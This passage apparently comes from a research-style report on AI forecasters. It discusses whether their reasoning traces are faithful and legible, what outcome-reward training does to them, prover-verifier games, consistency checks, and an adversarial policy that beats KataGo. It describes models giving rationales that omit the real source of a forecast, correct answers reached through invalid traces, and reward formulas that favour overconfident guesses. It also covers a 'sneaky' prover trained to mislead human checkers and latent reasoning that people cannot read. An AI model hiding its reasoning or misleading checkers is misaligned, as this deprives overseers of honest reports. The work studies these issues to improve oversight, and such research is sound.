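In the hint experiments, a model can choose the hinted letter without working anything out, so its answer doesn't depend on the trace. Other tasks are too long to do in one pass. A model that multiplies two very long numbers may have to write down intermediate results, and changing one of them would probably change the final answer. We should expect traces to be more faithful on tasks like this, at least about the steps the model needs.

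The evidence is consistent with this expectation but doesn't prove it. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and inserted mistakes into them, and Young reports that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied, the written remark about point A strongly affected the final answer. But a model's answer can depend both on its written steps and on something those steps leave out.

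Forecasting includes both kinds of task. A model can't know this week's news unless it searches for it, and a log of its searches shows which pages it opened. Searching can also improve the forecast. When Liptay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 research summaries prepared in advance instead of letting it search, its Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed. But nothing forces the model to write down how it got from the evidence to a number, such as why the chance is 31% and not 24%. If it has seen a market price, it can skip the research and still give a good answer. The search log is therefore better evidence of how a system reached its forecast than its written explanation is.

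### Mistakes that readers can find

Reading a system's reasons and its research can still reveal errors. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch tested AI systems on 1,417 past questions from October 2025. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which the best single system, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had done worst, either in absolute terms or compared with a more accurate forecaster that FutureSearch had built. They thought most of these forecasts were good despite their scores, but they found significant reasoning errors on 24 questions, counting only errors that the system repeated in a second run. Many of the errors involved the motives of political and business leaders, or whether those leaders would do what they had said.

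One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. Their union had started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, which was too early to count. The Opus system gave a 72% chance, relying on the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total", with "no going back". But the president had also said that the union would meet before deciding what to do. The system's trace mentions this in its research but not in its final analysis. FutureSearch's stronger forecaster gave 30%, because negotiations were progressing and the union usually gave the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

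Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. The Opus system put the probability at 30%, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill without holding one. It ran 17 searches about the bill and its procedural status, but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The stronger forecaster put the probability at 70%, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

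In its second run, the system found information about COP30 but still gave only 35%. This suggests that the main problem was how much weight it gave to the earlier delays, rather than missing information about the summit. The two runs differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test. A researcher could check the cause suggested by the trace by adding one article about the summit to the material from the first run and seeing whether the forecast changes.

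The reviewers looked only at forecasts that had scored badly, so they would have missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons, as Liptay and colleagues acknowledge. These would include any forecast that copied an accurate market price without saying so. The stronger forecaster is also FutureSearch's own system and may be partly tuned to these questions.

Prophet Arena checks whether the written reasons fit the number, which is a narrower question. Yang and colleagues had a language model rate this fit from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 3.97, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.67, Grok 4 3.48, Claude Sonnet 4 3.39 and Llama 4 Scout 2.37. People also rated 170 of the predictions on this and four other aspects of the reasoning, and their ratings differed from the model's by less than half a point on average. A poor fit suggests that the number came from somewhere other than the stated reasons.

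A good fit is much less informative. In the coalition example, a small majority and two rebels would support 31% about as well as 50%, so both rationales could get a high rating even though the price had determined most of the difference between the forecasts. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with language models that explain people's choices, which can predict a choice correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

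## Language models rewarded for right answers: does their reasoning become harder to read?

A rationale that leaves out the market price is still easy to read, but the way developers train reasoning models gives some reason to expect the baffling rationales that Schwarz predicts.

Language models first learn to predict each word of text that people have written, so they come to write much as people do. For reasoning models, developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, and a program checks each attempt's final answer but not its reasoning trace. Training then makes every word of the successful attempts more likely and every word of the unsuccessful ones less likely. If an attempt reasons half in Chinese and reaches the right answer, its Chinese words become more likely too.

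### Training on forecast scores

An AI forecaster's reward is usually the negative Brier score, which developers can calculate once the event resolves. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They gave it 10,000 questions from Polymarket, along with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. They went through the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorize the outcomes.

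In one of their methods, the model forecasts each question four times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. Suppose an event's true chance is 70% and the attempts give 70%, 60%, 95% and 40%. A positive number in the table means training makes that attempt's words more likely.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average over many such questions | Average if training also divides by the group's spread |
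|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| 60% | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 95% | +0.15 | −0.42 | −0.02 | +0.33 |
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.32 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

Across many questions, training favors the accurate forecast, but on a single question the 95% attempt gets the biggest boost seven times out of ten, even if its trace is nonsense. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that models trained to forecast can earn rewards without proper reasoning more easily than models trained on other tasks. A guess about a yes-or-no question is often right, whereas a nonsensical derivation seldom leads to the right answer to a math problem.

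The last column is for GRPO, the standard version of this method, which divides each result by the spread of rewards within the group. The division shrinks the large penalty for a confident mistake, and in the example it makes 95% the most rewarded forecast. When Turtel and colleagues used GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. An extreme forecast that surprises its readers may therefore come from the formula used in training rather than from insight.

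Removing the division led to a different fault, garbled text. When answering a question about Patrick Mahomes in the Super Bowl, the model switched between English and Chinese within a sentence. Other answers contained fragments such as "Lamar Jac. . . that". When the researchers added 100,000 machine-written questions to the training set, they also penalized out-of-place foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations. Gibberish became rarer but didn't disappear.

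The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. The run with penalties also used eleven times as much data, so we can't tell from Turtel and colleagues' results whether keeping the text readable reduced accuracy.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do its own research as well. It searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations, and forecasts the same event on several dates before the event resolves. The reward is again the Brier score, with small penalties for answers in the wrong format and for calling tools that don't exist. On events from March to May 2026, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on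 another. (Many of these questions have several possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs higher than for yes-or-no questions.)

This reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the reasoning. Ye and colleagues mainly report accuracy, not readability, but one of their experiments shows where the improvement came from. They collected the articles the model had found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model turned evidence into a probability, which is the hardest step for a reader to check. But the trained model was better by 0.035 even without articles, and that part of the gain probably reflects better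 general habits, such as less overconfidence, rather than a new skill.

Developers could also grade the research and the reasoning. *FutureWorld* (2026) mentions a system from UniPat AI that does this with a rubric, and objects that training with a rubric pursues the real goal only indirectly. A model might learn to score higher on the rubric without forecasting any better.

### What the theory proves

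Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have put the argument about rewards into mathematical form. They define a model's "language drift" as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's text, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If people write a given text with probability P and the model writes it with probability π, the drift is the sum over all possible texts of

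P × ln(P/π),

averaged over questions.

Suppose people would write a certain step in plain English 90% of the time and in shorthand 10% of the time. If a model uses plain English half the time, its drift is 0.37. At 1%, the drift is 3.8, and at 0.01% it is 8.0. When both versions lead to the right answer equally often, all three models get the same reward, so nothing in the reward stops the drift from growing. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds in general, and that training on a fixed set of example texts does limit the drift, because a model that drifts too far will predict those texts badly.

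Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. They take this to suggest that developers of the strongest models can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem proves less than that, because the definition of drift counts the final answer as part of the text. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never did would have infinite drift even if its reasoning read exactly like a person's. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, typical human reasoning followed by a right answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write a correct argument that few people would have thought of, in words that everyone understands, as human mathematicians often do in new proofs.

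The theorems show only what outcome rewards allow, so Sullivan and Koller tested what happens in practice, using three small models and grade-school math. They trained each model five times with outcome rewards and five times on worked solutions. They then cut each trace off at various points and had other small models guess its final answer without seeing the question. A trace counted as more legible when the guesses agreed better with the model's own answer.

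Llama's and Gemma's traces were harder to follow after training with outcome rewards, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. In one Llama trace, the cost of a dog was confused with the cost of grooming it. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, while the other two had to learn something new. Qwen was also by far the most accurate after training, at 79%, compared with 23% for Llama and 12% for Gemma. The drop in legibility therefore occurred with outcome-reward training on tasks that were new to the model, rather than with higher capability. But three tiny models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

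Training on examples doesn't guarantee readable or valid reasoning either, because a model imitates the text it is trained on, even if that text is scrambled. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial math problems for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from reasoning traces in which the researchers had shuffled a tenth of the words. On the hardest problems, none of these models' traces passed the check, but the models still got 60% of the answers right, about the same as the 58% for models trained on clean traces.

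On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on clean text came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Luck explains some of the correct answers, since always answering zero would score about 15%. Even so, a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted many derivations that don't support their answers.

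### Mixing Chinese and English

Language mixing is the best-documented change that outcome rewards cause. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used 500 math problems to compare related models at different stages of training in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. The table shows the share of Chinese-language problems on which each model switched languages.

| Model | Latest stage of training | Problems with a switch |
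|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and ratings | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (newer) | Outcome rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and ratings | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards, plus a reward for consistent language | 27.1% |

When the same problems were in English, these models switched languages on fewer than 1% of them. The training method again seems to matter more than capability, since the newer QwQ model mixed languages much less than the preview. Li and colleagues suspect that its developers had added a constraint. In another model, they found that mixing increased during outcome training. Mixed-language attempts tended to receive higher rewards than single-language ones, so training reinforced them.

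DeepSeek's developers trained a smaller relative of R1 with and without a reward for keeping to one language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward made little difference to the model's math results and slightly worsened its coding. It hasn't fully eliminated language mixing, since *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found it in R1.

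Li and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy, 5.6 percentage points on the math problems, when they blocked every non-Chinese word in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese questions. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* also reports gains when models had to reason in Latin or Chinese characters about questions written in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. In *x1* (2026), answers with more mixing than before did better than answers with less, but by under one percentage point.

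The 5.6-point loss may be larger than readable reasoning requires. Blocking words in a finished model interrupts habits it has already learned, whereas a model trained from the start to use one language could develop other habits. DeepSeek tested something closer to the second case and found only a slight loss.

Many of the switches also have ordinary reasons. The model uses English terms such as "polynomial long division" and "undefined", as bilingual people do, because the Chinese equivalents are longer and more ambiguous. A monolingual reader needs a translation to follow such a trace, but the thinking in it isn't strange.

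### Can people and weaker models follow the traces?

Emmons and colleagues used a language model to grade five models' reasoning traces for legibility and for whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 99.2% for legibility, and the five models scored between 95% and 99% on the second measure. Developers had used reinforcement learning heavily to train these models, so outcome rewards had not made their traces unreadable by 2025.

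*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) found that people had more trouble following R1's reasoning traces than three alternatives. R1 produced the traces while answering questions about which events happened at the same time. The alternatives were GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the traces, its separate explanations of the answers, and short, correct traces that a program generated from the facts. Each of 100 people rated five examples of one kind of text on a five-point scale.

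| | R1's trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The researchers also trained four smaller models on each kind of text. R1's traces, which people liked least, produced the most accurate version of three of the four models. The program's traces were among the worst for training.

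A rating of 3.46 out of 5 is above the middle of the scale, so people could partly follow R1's traces but found it tiring. Length is a likely reason, since R1 tends to be very wordy. Bhambri and colleagues compared different texts about the same answers, so their study doesn't show whether outcome rewards or greater capability made the traces hard to read. The two studies also used different questions, but the gap between the machine's near-perfect marks and people's 3.46 suggests that a language-model grader can give high marks to traces that take people a lot of effort to read.

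*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures legibility by whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. The study collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on math, science and logic questions. Two small models read the first part of a correct trace, from 2% up to all of it, and tried to finish the problem. A trace scores higher the more often the small models succeed, averaged over all these lengths.

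More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39) and there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked high on both. Longer traces generally helped the small models more, and GPT-OSS-120B writes short ones. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to showing that legibility falls as capability rises, but much of the pattern may come from how tersely each developer trains its models to write.

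The differences affected how well a weak model could find mistakes. On natural errors in math, one small checker scored 0.85 with R1's traces and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's, where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms. For graduate-level science questions, more useful traces didn't make checking easier once the researchers allowed for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because the checker didn't know the facts. Forecasting is probably more like the science questions, since a reader who knows nothing about Ethiopian politics can't tell whether a clearly written argument about it is right.

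### Shorter and denser

Some training deliberately rewards short reasoning, because each word takes time and money to generate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), such training produced a "telegraphic" style, with notes such as "cosine even, sine odd" instead of full sentences. Words like "but" and "however" became rarer. When the researchers went back to rewarding accuracy, most of the normal style returned.

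Schwarz's description of Claude Fable's writing resembles this style. He told the interviewers in The Transcript Desk that he expects more of it as models grow and developers' later training becomes more specialized. Other users have noticed something similar. Sullivan and Koller mention that people now build "Claudish-to-English translators", one of which turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The original is irritating, but the idea is simple and the translation keeps everything important.

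Sullivan and Koller reproduce a less readable example, a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by the research organization METR. It includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions," which nobody could translate with confidence. A single fragment can't show how common such passages are.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the reasoning becomes harder to read, because many leading developers keep their models' raw reasoning private. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries. The best measurements of legibility therefore come from open models that are no longer among the strongest.

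### Reasoning without words

When a model writes a trace, it computes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and uses it to choose the next word or part of a word. It then reads that word back in before it continues. In "latent reasoning", the model skips the word and feeds the vector itself into the next step. It can repeat this many times before it writes anything.

Vectors are attractive because they can hold much more information than words. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000 bits. A vector might also represent several possible continuations at once, whereas a sentence follows only one.

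Emmons and colleagues list latent reasoning among the changes that could leave people unable to read a model's thinking. A translator for dense prose would not help, because the reasoning would not be written in words. Researchers would have to study the model's internal numbers directly, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network, and that work recovered only one small part of how the network chooses its moves. A forecaster built this way could still list its sources and write a rationale, but it would write the rationale after doing most of its thinking.

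### Training a model to be checkable

If rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage readable reasoning, developers can add a reward for readability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a human reader, who may also be less capable than the system being checked.

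In each round of the game, the researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers. Then they train the prover, which they randomly tell to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In both roles the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, but a helpful prover's solution must be correct and a sneaky prover's must be wrong. In the next round, the verifier's training includes the new sneaky solutions.

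Suppose the prover is in the helpful role, and the verifier gives one correct solution a 90% chance of being right and another correct solution 40%. The first earns more, and any wrong solution earns less than either. The prover therefore earns more by writing correct solutions in a form the verifier can check. Without the sneaky role, it might earn just as much by finding a style that the verifier always rates highly.

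Kirchner and colleagues had people check solutions under time pressure. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training produces a model that is better at misleading people.

A prover trained only for correct answers was the most accurate, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover was less accurate than that one, though more accurate than the model had been at the start. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in exchange for legibility a "legibility tax".

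The legibility tax may arise because one model has to both solve a problem and make its solution easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives these jobs to separate models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy didn't fall, and the translations looked easier to check, but the paper leaves large-scale tests with human readers to future work.

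Both games require labels for which solutions are correct, and these are hard to assign to forecasts because good reasoning can still be followed by the less likely outcome. If researchers labeled a 70% forecast wrong whenever the event didn't happen, they would train the verifier to give some good reasoning low scores. In simulated worlds that can be replayed, researchers could avoid this problem by labeling each forecast by how close it came to the true probability.

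### Is an explanation written afterwards enough?

If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found the proof that way or wrote it up later. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define legibility as the ability to verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reasoned.

A forecast has no proof, so a reader can check the facts it cites but not the step from those facts to the number. Explanations written after the answer also read well whether or not they are sound. The explanations that people rated 4.28 in Bhambri and colleagues' study came from a prompt that told the model the answer was correct and asked it to explain why. A model could probably explain a wrong answer almost as smoothly.

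Researchers could give rationales a harder test, similar to those used for math by Sullivan and Koller, and by Roytburg and colleagues. They would remove the probability from a rationale, give the rest to a second forecaster with no other information, and ask for a probability. If the original forecast was 70% and the second forecaster's answers range from 40% to 80%, the rationale doesn't contain enough to explain the figure. If the second forecaster comes close to 70% each time, and over several hundred questions scores as well as the original system, the rationale contains what a reader needs, even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

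A translator could make a forecaster's dense reasoning clear enough to pass this test if the reasons are all there in compressed form. But if the forecaster's accuracy depends on a pattern it doesn't write down, the second forecaster would do worse than the first even with a translation, and the difference between their scores would measure how much the explanation leaves out.

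## Consistency checks and the Go exploit: finding mistakes in a system stronger than its examiner

Even if nobody can follow a system's reasoning, an examiner can look for contradictions among its answers. Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right figures, but a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

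Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The examiner needs a rule for how the true answers must be related when the questions are related in a certain way. The examiner has to understand the rule but doesn't have to know any of the answers. A violation proves that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, but not which one.

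### Equal positions, unequal evaluations

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, giving it enough search to play far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position shouldn't affect this rating. For example, if the two players swap set-ups and the turn swaps too, the player to move has the same chances as before. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.

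| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate. A beginner who couldn't have found the right move can see that the two estimates contradict each other.

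Giving the system eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also looked for failures by starting with 1,000 random positions, keeping those with the largest contradictions, combining and altering them, and repeating the process. This found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, but fewer mild ones.

They then compared two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with evaluation rules written by experts, giving each enough search to play about as well as Leela. Contradictions larger than 0.5 were at least twice as common in the neural version on every check, so two programs can play about equally well and still differ a lot in how consistent they are.

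The same method found many more failures in GPT-4's forecasts. When Fluri and colleagues asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Some of the sports records it predicted were worse in later years than in earlier ones, which is impossible. It did worst on a rule linking conditional probabilities, which it strongly violated in 58.8% of cases. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

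### Rules that forecasts have to obey

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. The table shows five of them, with invented answers about whether a government will fall by June (A) and whether there will be an early election (B).

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that the government falls, 50% that it doesn't |
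| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 60% that it "falls", 45% that it "loses power" |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it can't be more likely | 30% that it falls by May, 25% that it falls by June |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B, 60% for at least one, 20% for both |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B if A happens, 30% for both |

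Another of the ten checks is whether an overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities under each possible outcome. If the government has a 70% chance of falling when the budget fails and a 30% chance when it passes, and the budget is equally likely to pass or fail, the government's overall chance of falling must be 50%.

Software writes the related questions, and a language model checks that they are related as intended. The forecaster then answers each question without seeing its other answers.

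### A bet that can't lose

Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction is by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Suppose a system has to buy and sell tickets at prices equal to its own probabilities, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. The system gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. A trader sells it one ticket of each kind and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities had added up to less than 100%, the trader would have bought both tickets instead.

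The trader can also make a sure profit from the conditional example in the table. They sell a ticket on "the government falls and there is an early election" for 30 cents. They then spend 40 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the government falls and an election follows, and is refunded if the government doesn't fall. They also spend 20 cents on four tenths of a ticket on the government falling.

| What happens | "Both" ticket, sold | Conditional ticket, bought | Part of a "falls" ticket, bought | Total |
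|---|---|---|---|---|
| It falls and there is an election | −70¢ | +60¢ | +20¢ | +10¢ |
| It falls and there is no election | +30¢ | −40¢ | +20¢ | +10¢ |
| It doesn't fall | +30¢ | 0¢ | −20¢ | +10¢ |

At fixed prices, the trader could repeat these bets forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader trades, and use the largest profit the trader can guarantee there. If a system gives probability p to an event and r to its opposite, this profit is

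−2 ln( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) ).

The profit is about 0.01 for answers of 60% and 50%, and about 0.057 for 89% and 1%, even though both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. The larger figure is reasonable, because the 89% answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second answer puts that chance at only 1%. The researchers count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, so the pair of 60% and 50% is right at the limit.

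By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks and more than half of the paraphrase checks.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared these failures with Brier scores on two sets of questions, one from forecasting sites and one that they generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate.

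| Compared with the Brier score | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

More capable models tend to be better at everything, so some correlation is expected. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The conditional check did much better, probably because it requires three estimates that fit together, whereas a model can pass the negation check just by recognizing that one question is the reverse of another. These results come from a small number of forecasters, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

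Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (a Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens), Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's returns on various shares. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges, one question at a time. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when the total should have been 78.33%.

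Andrews and Sarkar divide the guaranteed profit by the total amount staked, so the earlier pair of 60% and 50% would yield a profit of 5 cents per dollar. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in accuracy. Consistency checks can therefore distinguish forecasters with far fewer questions than a tournament needs, as long as the two rankings continue to agree.

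The researchers studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely. Its contradictions grew when the person asking mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and grew much more when the person mentioned a gut feeling of 70%. Chance variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The contradictions almost disappeared when the model got all 14 questions at once, so it could evidently produce consistent probabilities but didn't when it answered them one at a time.

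The best models of late 2026 pass the simplest checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models followed the weighted-average rule on artificial problems with known probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

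Consistency is harder on real questions that require research. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on ForecastBench questions and their opposites. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 100%. The model's average squared error on this negation check was 0.047, the same as if every pair's total were off by about 22 points.

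### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including the negation check. It fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe one that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities never contradict each other, so a trader can't guarantee a profit by betting against it, but will almost certainly make a lot of money.

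Developers could also remove the contradictions without improving the forecasts. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions on a chosen check. It did better on that check, but its accuracy and its results on the other checks didn't reliably improve. An examiner should therefore keep some checks secret from the developers.

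Yuan and colleagues explain why correcting only the numbers may not help. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction changes both figures to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction made it less accurate.

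The researchers therefore trained a small model to read the forecaster's evidence and written reasons for a group of related questions, and then revise the forecasts. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the evidence and reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Changing the forecasts just enough to make them consistent improved it by 2.8%. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

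This is good evidence that an AI forecaster's written material can contain useful information that its probability leaves out. It doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, because the material also included facts from the forecaster's research, which would be useful to the second model even if the reasons were unfaithful.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Contradictions are one sign of a mistake. In a game, an examiner can also look for an opponent that beats the system. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

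Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, which played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. Its first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo, and it moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

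The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under a scoring rule used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and adding a simple rule stopped it. The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version, and it exposed a serious weakness. KataGo misjudges whether certain large ring-shaped groups of its own stones are safe from capture.

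When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists cases in which KataGo missed the right move even after examining a billion positions. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

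The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. A single scale of playing strength can't represent these results, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about placing AI on one scale of intelligence.

In a typical game that it lost, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and it often lowered this estimate only one move before the adversary captured the group. If those estimates had been right, KataGo would have lost fewer than one in a hundred games with estimates that high. Its estimates were much better in ordinary games, so accuracy there didn't show that they could be trusted in these positions.

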